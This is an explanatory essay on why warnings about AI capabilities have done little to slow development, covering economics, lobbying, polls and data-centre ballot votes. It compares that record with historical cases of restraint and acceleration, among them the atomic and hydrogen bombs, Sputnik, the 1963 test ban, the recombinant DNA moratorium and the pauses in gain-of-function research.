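The simplest reason is economic growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in computing equipment and software, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. This calculation overstates AI's contribution, because the country imports many of the chips and would have spent some of the money on something else. Still, a president who ordered a halt to frontier training would risk one of the economy's main sources of growth.

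Governments also want AI for their armed forces and fear rivals with better AI. Cruz described AI as an economic and ideological race with China when he objected to Warner's bill. A government could accept every safety warning and still think that falling behind a rival is more dangerous, and officials who think so have reason to try to acquire new capabilities.

Lobbying mattered in some of the earlier fights. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against candidates who favour strict AI laws, with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

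By the autumn of 2026, however, lobbying was a less convincing explanation for federal inaction, because Amodei, Altman and Musk were all publicly asking for more government oversight and Trump was resisting it. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington. Still, companies can ask for regulation in general while opposing every particular bill, and a voluntary accord burdens them less than a law would. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of the share price.

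Politicians also have to consider what voters will blame them for. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a slowdown would cut the chance of an AI disaster during a president's term from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would prevent a disaster in one term out of a hundred, and even then nobody could tell that it had. But voters would see the lost growth and any gains by China in every term. A president who cares about humanity might accept that trade, but one who cares mainly about the next election probably would not.

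The president would also be blamed for a disaster after years of inaction, unless someone else could take the blame. The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", so if something goes wrong, the president can point to the company's signature. The companies also had a political reason to look cautious. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress under Democratic control, despite their warm welcome at the White House.

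### Majorities in favour of going slower

The United States would probably have slowed AI development already if politicians followed only opinion polls. Three surveys asked Americans fairly directly about slowing AI. YouGov ran one for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. Gallup ran another with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. The third came from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

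| Pollster and date | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Gallup, April to May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% go fast |
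| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Several policies on superhuman AI | 64% not until developers prove it safe and controllable, or never |

Roussel and colleagues also cite about 60 percent support for the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter. The largest majority came from the survey by Gallup's partner, which is not seeking AI regulation. The other two organisations in the table are, and may have chosen questions that favoured it. All these polls predate the incidents of 2026, which have probably not increased public support for faster development.

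The questions are still rather easy to agree with. Hardly anyone wants superhuman AI before it is safe, and none of the questions mentions what people might have to give up to delay it. Gallup mentions slower development but not the possibility of slower wage growth or a Chinese lead. Support would presumably fall if it did, though it could fall a long way from 80 percent and still be a majority.

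People may also hold an opinion about AI without basing their vote on it. If 70 percent of voters want AI to slow down but nearly all of them choose a candidate because of prices or immigration, a politician can safely ignore that majority. An investor who stands to lose a fortune will follow an AI bill far more closely than the average voter does.

The majority that wants slower AI development also doesn't agree on a particular law. Some want a ban and others want testing, and in September 2026 senators were promoting at least four different approaches. Opponents of a bill also have many chances to stop it. One senator stopped Warner's bill, and a determined minority can block most ordinary bills. A committee chair can decline to schedule a vote on a bill, and the president can veto it.

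### Voters against data centres

On 3 November 2026, many Americans voted on measures that could slow AI development. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centres. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026).

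Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Some may also have disliked AI itself, but a factory that used as much power and water would have drawn objections too. The votes are therefore poor evidence that people were acting on warnings about dangerous capabilities.

Local opposition to data centres helps to explain why warnings about AI capabilities have achieved so little. People near a proposed data centre can expect to pay for it themselves, and soon, while the harm from a future model is uncertain and would fall on everyone. A ballot measure also lets them decide directly, without a committee chair or senator being able to block it. And the argument that slowing down would let China get ahead, which is so effective in Washington, has little force in a town that isn't competing with China.

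Local anger has also reached Congress. In September Senate Democrats blocked a House-passed bill meant to shield consumers from the energy costs of data centres because they thought it was too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). So both parties at least felt they had to offer voters something on electricity bills. Trump still wants more data centres, and backed them alongside the accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

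The votes have probably had little effect on the pace of development so far. A company that loses in one town can try another town or country, and the chips already installed keep running. If refusals spread, finding sites and power would take longer, and developers would have less computing power for research than they had planned. That would slow frontier AI, but crudely, because the refusals would block data centres regardless of whether they would train a dangerous model or serve customers with an old one. The delay would also come whether or not safety researchers could use the time.

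## When has a warning sped a technology up?

Fear of a rival has led governments to develop technology faster before. The United States built the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and a large space programme after alarming news, and each time officials worried mainly about what another country might do. Fallout from nuclear tests was a different kind of warning because it fell on everyone, and it helped bring about a treaty in 1963. But that treaty changed where countries tested weapons much more than it slowed the development of new ones.

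### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy. A neutron (a particle found in atomic nuclei) would strike an atom and free two neutrons, which would strike two more atoms, and so on. Two years later he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists were unimpressed, because they thought the reaction would not work and because secrecy went against their idea of science. They were right that the mechanisms Szilard was then considering would not work.

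In January 1939 Szilard heard that scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom. A bomb might be possible if splitting it released neutrons. He expected war within the year. He recalls in *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967) that he proposed secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

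Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris was the most likely to find neutrons from fission first. Szilard first mentioned bombs to Joliot on 2 February, when he warned that they would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". He asked Joliot only to expect a cable if the Americans decided to withhold their results, and no cable came for eight weeks. Fermi also wrote to Joliot that week, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. The French therefore knew they had a competitor and had little reason to think he would wait. In March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

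Szilard's friends sent a firmer proposal on 31 March. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi had reluctantly agreed to hold back his own paper, and two prominent British physicists promised support.

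Joliot's team still refused. They disliked secrecy, and they wanted credit for their discoveries so they could raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. An American news service had made matters worse by wrongly reporting that a Washington group had already announced the same discovery. Joliot wrote to Szilard in April that he agreed with a pact in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory able to do the research. He may have been willing to wait if everyone else did.

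On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, which is still enough for a chain reaction. After the estimate appeared, many physicists took the possibility seriously. One warned the British government, and several wrote to German ministries. Two of them, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, told the German War Office that the first country to use a nuclear explosive would have an unsurpassable advantage. According to Weart, the French results set off official research programmes in both Britain and Germany.

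Secrecy worked better in 1940, when war had made it obvious whom to keep results from. Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and Columbia kept the result secret. German physicists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and relied instead on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. That summer, American physicists set up their own committee to screen papers on fission. Their secrecy may have slowed Germany, but it was never meant to slow the United States, where they kept sharing results with each other.

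### The bomb after the German threat

Once he could not keep fission secret, Szilard tried to make sure Germany would not get a bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany might be interested in them. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which promised $6,000 for materials. Szilard recalls that between June 1939 and April 1940 nobody in the United States did any experiments on whether a chain reaction was possible. Columbia did not get a $40,000 contract for the work until autumn 1940.

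Fear of a German bomb was therefore not enough to start a large programme. Einstein's letter had given officials a reason to want a bomb in 1939, but the government became much more interested in 1941, when a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time for the war. The United States eventually spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, the programme to build the bomb, and tested the first one in July 1945.

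By then Germany had long since given up on building a bomb. FAS (1994), an organisation of American scientists, reports that British atomic scientists knew by summer 1943 that Germany would not get one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not convinced until late 1944, according to a comment by his biographer Stan Norris under Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012).

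Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He left in December 1944, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, he explains why other scientists stayed. Most often, they wanted to see whether the theory was right. Some hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

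Rotblat's departure may have been less simple than his own account suggests. According to Wellerstein, Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks British officials pushed him out, because a dispute with Groves over French scientists had made it convenient to remove non-British members from the British team. Rotblat's wife was also still in Poland. He may well have left for the reason he gave, but if so, it is even more striking that hardly anyone joined him.

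The project's leaders had found other reasons to continue. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes Groves's record of a March 1945 conversation in which he and the under-secretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Groves also worried that failing to use the bomb would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. In July Szilard gathered signatures for a petition against using the bomb on Japan before giving the country a chance to surrender on published terms. Groves did not pass the petition on until August, and it never reached President Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

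### Was it safe not to build the hydrogen bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In 1945, most American atomic scientists had estimated that this would take four or five years, and York points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that it took four years and six weeks from the first American test. Most officials were surprised anyway. Some of them wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion by fusing hydrogen nuclei. They expected it to be up to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

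The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build the Super, a hydrogen bomb. On 30 October, all eight members present at the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended against it. Their chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Six members thought the United States should renounce the Super unconditionally, while the other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge.

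They objected to the bomb on moral grounds because its power had no upper limit and it might become a weapon of genocide. They also thought the country already had enough atomic bombs to do without it safely. They still supported other weapons work, and in the same report they recommended studying how to produce more nuclear material and intensifying work on battlefield atomic weapons.

Senator Brien McMahon gave the fullest reply, in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, also wrote to Truman in favour of the bomb, in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised the defence secretary that it would be "intolerable" if the Soviet Union alone had one.

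| Why the committee thought restraint was safe | The reply |
|---|---|
| Atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with | McMahon: it would take about 143 of them to destroy as large an area as one big Super |
| The Soviet Union might not build a Super within a decade | Strauss: Soviet scientists knew the principle and might have started years earlier |
| The United States could probably detect a Soviet test | McMahon: by then it would be too late to catch up |
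| An American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one | Joint Chiefs: American restraint would not stop it either |

Neither side was relying on the Soviet Union to hold back. They disagreed mainly about how bad it would be to come second. McMahon accused the committee of contradicting itself. He argued that if the Super added little to existing weapons, it deserved no special objection, and if it was vastly more destructive, it would decide a war. But a weapon can kill many more people without being much more useful in war. McMahon acknowledged that even Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, small enough to attack with ordinary atomic bombs, although he thought the Super would have other targets.

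The commissioners voted three to two against developing the Super at that time (Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*). The minority, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international controls first, and to build the bomb only if that failed. Truman did not try this before deciding.

On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). Some supporters disliked the weapon as much as its opponents did. The chemist Harold Urey told Time he was very unhappy to conclude that the United States should build the bomb, but he did not think the country should "intentionally lose the armaments race".

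The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, codenamed Mike, on 1 November 1952, 33 months after the announcement. The committee had given an all-out effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Mike was about 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bombs.

York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead regardless, and that the United States would have started its own crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953, which got part of its energy from fusion.

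| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case, the two countries would have reached the weapon at about the same time. The United States would still have had more atomic bombs, including one of 500 kilotons, more than 20 times as powerful as those used in 1945. In the case York thought most likely, the Soviet Union would have taken longer without the American example. The Mike test proved that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given Soviet scientists clues to how it worked, in which case the American effort to stay ahead also helped the Soviet Union catch up.

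Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is good evidence that the Soviet Union would not have held back in response, but it doesn't refute York, who had already assumed that. A better objection is that York had the benefit of hindsight. The committee was probably right that waiting was safe, but in 1949 nobody in Washington knew how far Soviet scientists had got. Truman would have had to trust an estimate of Soviet progress when the last official one had just proved wrong.

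### Sputnik and the research budget

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It weighed 84 kilograms, over 50 times as much as the test satellite that the United States tried and failed to launch that December. Sputnik was harmless, but many Americans realised that a rocket able to put it into orbit could probably carry a nuclear warhead to their cities.

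Senior officials learned much less from the launch than the public did. Both countries had announced in 1955 that they intended to launch satellites. That year, President Eisenhower's advisers warned him that the first country to launch one would gain prestige and that people would connect the launch with long-range missiles. In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested such a missile. Eisenhower also had photographs from spy flights that gave him a fairly reassuring picture of Soviet forces, but he could not publish them without revealing the flights.

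President Eisenhower did not think Sputnik justified a crash programme, but Congress and the public wanted a response. In 1958 the government created the space agency NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency for military research. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over several years for areas such as science, mathematics and foreign languages.

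| Fiscal year | National Science Foundation | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $40 million | – |
| 1959 | $134 million | $331 million |
| 1961 | $176 million | $964 million |
| 1963 | $323 million | $3,674 million |

The budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, had already risen from $16 million to $40 million the year before Sputnik, so it would probably have kept growing anyway. But it is hard to explain why it more than tripled in two years without the satellite. Most of NASA's growth came after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961 and President Kennedy responded by promising to land someone on the Moon.

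Sputnik also fed fears of a "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range missiles than the United States. In September 1961, American intelligence used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. As with the German bomb, an exaggerated fear had started a programme that continued after the facts were known, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles.

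Sputnik has since become the standard comparison for a rival's breakthrough, including AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol.

### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

Building weapons faster seemed a sensible answer to a Soviet bomb or rocket, but it was no answer to fallout, which got worse as countries tested more. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, codenamed Bravo, in the Pacific. Radioactive ash fell on people in the Marshall Islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists later found that milk and children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from nuclear tests.

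At first, the military reasons for testing outweighed concern about fallout. Three months after Bravo, the General Advisory Committee (1954) still called the test programme one of the most important parts of the weapons effort. But in October 1956, Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Eisenhower that the testing question had two components, fear of fallout and disarmament (Strauss (1956), in *Memorandum for the President*).

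The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted nearly three years. In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a meeting at the Kremlin that he had decided to resume. According to *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, from the American Institute of Physics, only the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected openly. He argued that new tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security, but he then helped prepare them. The United States resumed testing within weeks of the first Soviet explosion, and in 1962 the two countries carried out more than 170 tests, more than in any other year.

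That October, the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. The Cuban missile crisis was a warning about both sides, because each leader had seen how easily he might lose control of events. Ten months later, in August 1963, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The crisis and the fear of fallout probably both contributed to the treaty, but it also required the governments to give up little. They had just finished large series of tests, and they could continue testing underground. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, so neither had to rely on trust. Negotiators had discussed a complete ban, but small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Kennedy won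 support for the treaty in the Senate partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which was what people worried about fallout most wanted. Radioactivity in the air fell over the following years. France and China refused to sign, and France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980.

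The treaty did much less to slow weapons development. Both the United States and the Soviet Union conducted about two-thirds of their nuclear tests after signing it. The treaty made very large explosions harder to test, but both countries went on to develop missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. In August 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a moratorium on Soviet tests, as *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2019) describes. He said it would last only until the end of the year unless the United States stopped testing too, but the United States continued.

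## When have scientists stopped work because of their own warning?

Physicists could not agree to keep fission secret in 1939, but biologists have several times halted experiments they thought might be dangerous, before anyone was harmed. They stopped only a narrow set of experiments, for months or a few years, mostly in laboratories that depended on public money. Since 2025 the US government has cut off funding for a much wider range of work on dangerous microbes, in a delayed response to COVID-19.

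### The 1974 letter

Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* describes how Paul Berg of Stanford University joined the DNA of two viruses in 1971. DNA joined from different sources is called recombinant DNA. Berg planned to put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. But one of the viruses, SV40, causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that escaped bacteria could spread its genes to people. Berg gave up that part of the experiment.

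By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found an easier method using plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Other laboratories soon asked for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked that some of these laboratories were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had abandoned.

Berg then chaired a committee for the National Academy of Sciences, which published a letter on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

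- making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to produce toxins that those bacteria did not already have, or that combined resistances in ways not found in nature
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

They also wanted scientists to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask anyone to stop. Other recombinant DNA work could continue. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They called for an international meeting early the next year.

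Nobody had been harmed, and the eleven signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They included Cohen and Boyer, who were giving up uses of their own method.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. One reason may be that academic scientists get credit for an experiment only by publishing it. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to hide the result or admit the violation. A company has less need to publish because it can profit from a discovery while keeping the method secret.

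### Asilomar and the rules that followed

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers took precautions in proportion to the estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The precautions would be strictest at first and would change as scientists learned more. They also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous for any laboratory that existed at the time.

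In June 1976 NIH issued rules for the researchers it funded. The rules set four levels of laboratory containment and banned six kinds of experiment, including copying DNA from the most dangerous microbes and releasing organisms with recombinant DNA into the environment. NIH relaxed the rules in 1978 and several more times by 1982, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. By then, tests had shown that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the gut, and that a tumour virus's DNA is much less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. Scientists also wanted fewer restrictions, but the new evidence was a good reason to relax the rules.

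The 1974 Berg letter caused little or no delay to most recombinant DNA work. Experiments under its voluntary moratorium stopped for the seven months until the Asilomar conference, or for 23 months if researchers waited for the NIH rules. The riskiest experiments, such as some with cancer viruses, were probably delayed four or five years.

The field as a whole seems to have lost much less time. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, and in September 1978 it announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria. A rival Harvard team had to take its insulin experiment to a British military laboratory to meet the containment rules, while Genentech used synthetic DNA, which faced lighter rules. The restrictions therefore affected which team made insulin first, but they probably didn't delay it by more than a year or two.

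### Whom did Asilomar protect?

Critics argue that Asilomar protected scientists from outside regulation. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, and nearly all the decision-makers were scientists. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The historian Susan Wright argues that scientists kept control of the problem by treating it as one of laboratory containment, which they understood best.

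Later events largely support the critics. Members of Congress proposed more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, scientists lobbied against them, and none became law. Oversight stayed with NIH, which also paid for much of the research. Its rules did not legally bind companies that took no federal money, though many companies said they followed them. NIH is only now planning to replace those rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove "red tape" for low-risk research.

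But Berg had abandoned his own experiment in 1971, when no politician was threatening to regulate it. Scientists can be sincerely worried and also prefer to write the rules themselves. Lawyers at Asilomar warned participants that they could face expensive lawsuits if someone got hurt, and many took the need for rules more seriously afterwards. A credible threat of lawsuits or regulation may therefore make voluntary restraint more likely, even if scientists hold back partly to avoid stricter rules.

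### Bird flu researchers stop for a year

Research that gives a virus or other microbe new abilities is often called gain-of-function research. Much of it is harmless, but experiments that make a microbe deadlier or help it spread are controversial. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Tokyo altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

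On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could help H5N1 spread between mammals. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that they modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium. Few people had to agree to the pause. The Blaze's *Scientists put controversial research with deadly lab-bred bird flu on hold* (2012) quotes Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the research, as saying, "There aren't a lot of people who are doing that."

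The 2012 pause had a less demanding purpose than the 1974 pause. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) explain in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that they wanted time to describe the benefits of the work and the safety measures already in place. Berg's committee had wanted to find out how dangerous the experiments were before anyone went ahead, whereas the flu researchers already thought theirs were worth doing.

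They nevertheless accepted a longer pause when a World Health Organization meeting recommended waiting until authorities had settled the safety conditions. A US advisory board had first wanted to remove details from the two papers, but it changed its mind, and both appeared in full during the pause. By October, the leaders thought it unreasonable to wait for every country to decide. In January 2013, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, who had started the moratorium, declared it over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, although they said only some countries had met its aims.

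### The funding pause of 2014

The next halt came from the government, after accidents in its own laboratories. In June 2014, dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. In July, someone found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus, and news emerged that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. That month, a group of scientists that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had helped bring together called for a careful comparison of risks and benefits. The group's statement and an opposing one that expressed confidence in existing safety standards each drew hundreds of signatures, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024).

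On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals through the air. Researchers could still study natural strains, and the pause did not cover computer models or work on isolated genes. An agency head could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. In answers published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said it had stopped work under existing contracts but had asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

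NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected. The final number was 21, and 10 of them later received exemptions, according to the NIH director's figures in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Officials had expected to finish their review in less than a year, but the pause lasted 38 months, until December 2017. If the other 11 projects each lost that much time, they lost about 35 project-years in total, in addition to whatever time the exempted projects lost while waiting. That is a long delay for a small field, in which perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest work, as estimated by an expert quoted by Undark.

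The pause also stopped some work that turned out to be low-risk. The virologist Andrew Pekosz had to suspend all his laboratory's seasonal flu research, although he was not proposing to create a new virus.

After 2017 the government could fund such experiments again if a federal committee reviewed them first. By 2024 the committee had reviewed only four projects and found two acceptable, according to *Research Reviews* from ASPR, the federal office responsible for health emergencies. It approved two flu projects that had been subject to the 2014 pause, but they did not get their money until 2019. The committee could also stop research by being slow. One scientist told Undark that a funding application submitted in February 2022 to study mutations in the COVID-19 virus was rejected in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so long.

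### Five years after COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people, and nobody has settled how it began. Some scientists and officials think it began with an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that had received NIH money for work on coronaviruses. Others, including many virologists, think the virus spread to people from animals.

For five years the US government did not ban gain-of-function research. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that critics objected that the existing reviews were largely secret and did not cover projects without federal money. Florida passed a law against such research in 2023. In May 2024 the White House announced that more experiments would need special review, but Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes the new rules as narrower than an earlier proposal.

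Those rules took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research" that directed officials to revise or replace the rules. The order covered work that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, such as making an infectious agent more harmful, helping it spread or making it resistant to treatment. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) said the agency would end funding for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, suspend it everywhere else, and accept no requests for exceptions.

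The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, and they took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal agencies from funding research that meets the definition. If a project might meet it, an independent body must review the project first. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban research that is entirely privately funded, nor does it ban designing dangerous microbes on a computer, unless the work is done with foreign "entities of concern". According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

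The government was still implementing the policy in late 2026. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Researchers whose work NIH paused in 2025 must wait for the agency's detailed requirements, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* describes another rule NIH announced in November, which will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow screening rules, starting in July 2027. That would make it harder to order the parts of a dangerous virus, but it would not stop a field of research.

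Even some supporters of tighter control doubt that the policy will stop the right experiments. Lipsitch, who campaigned for restrictions in 2014, thinks officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The policy is meant to prevent the next pandemic, but 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

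### Is COVID-19 still an example of an ignored warning?

The United States now permanently refuses to fund the kind of research that may have caused COVID-19, and the refusal covers a wider range of experiments than the 2014 pause did. Commentators on AI often cite COVID-19 to argue that even a disaster that kills millions may not bring restraint, because governments did not ban that research. This was a fair description of US policy until May 2025.

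The commentators can still argue that the response came very late. In 2014 the government acted within four months of accidents that are not known to have killed anyone, but after COVID-19 it took more than five years. The government probably acted faster in 2014 partly because nobody disputed what had happened and the laboratories were its own. People who thought the COVID-19 virus came from animals had no reason to see the pandemic as a warning about laboratories, and could even conclude that the world needed more research on dangerous viruses.

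Politics also shaped the response. Republicans campaigned hardest for restrictions, and the ban came after they won the presidency. A later president could reverse the ban, as Trump replaced the 2024 rules, and it does not bind companies that use their own money or other governments. COVID-19 therefore no longer supports the claim that restraint never follows a disaster, but it is decent evidence that such restraint can be late and poorly targeted.

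### Gene-edited babies and mirror bacteria

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The twins could pass the edits on to their children. Three years earlier, an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to make such heritable edits until doing so was safe and had broad public support. His experiment shows how easily one scientist can break a voluntary agreement when the tools are cheap and widely available.

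Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2019 Berg and 17 others called for a global moratorium on producing gene-edited babies, initially for perhaps five years. Governments never agreed to one, but many countries already prohibited the practice, and China later made it a crime. Scientists continued research on embryos they did not intend to implant. By 2025 several start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing.

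In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned that mirror bacteria could cause a global catastrophe. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which is still hypothetical, would use the opposite forms, and this might let it evade immune systems and the organisms that normally eat bacteria. The scientists asked researchers not to build mirror bacteria and funders not to support the work, unless new evidence showed it was safe.

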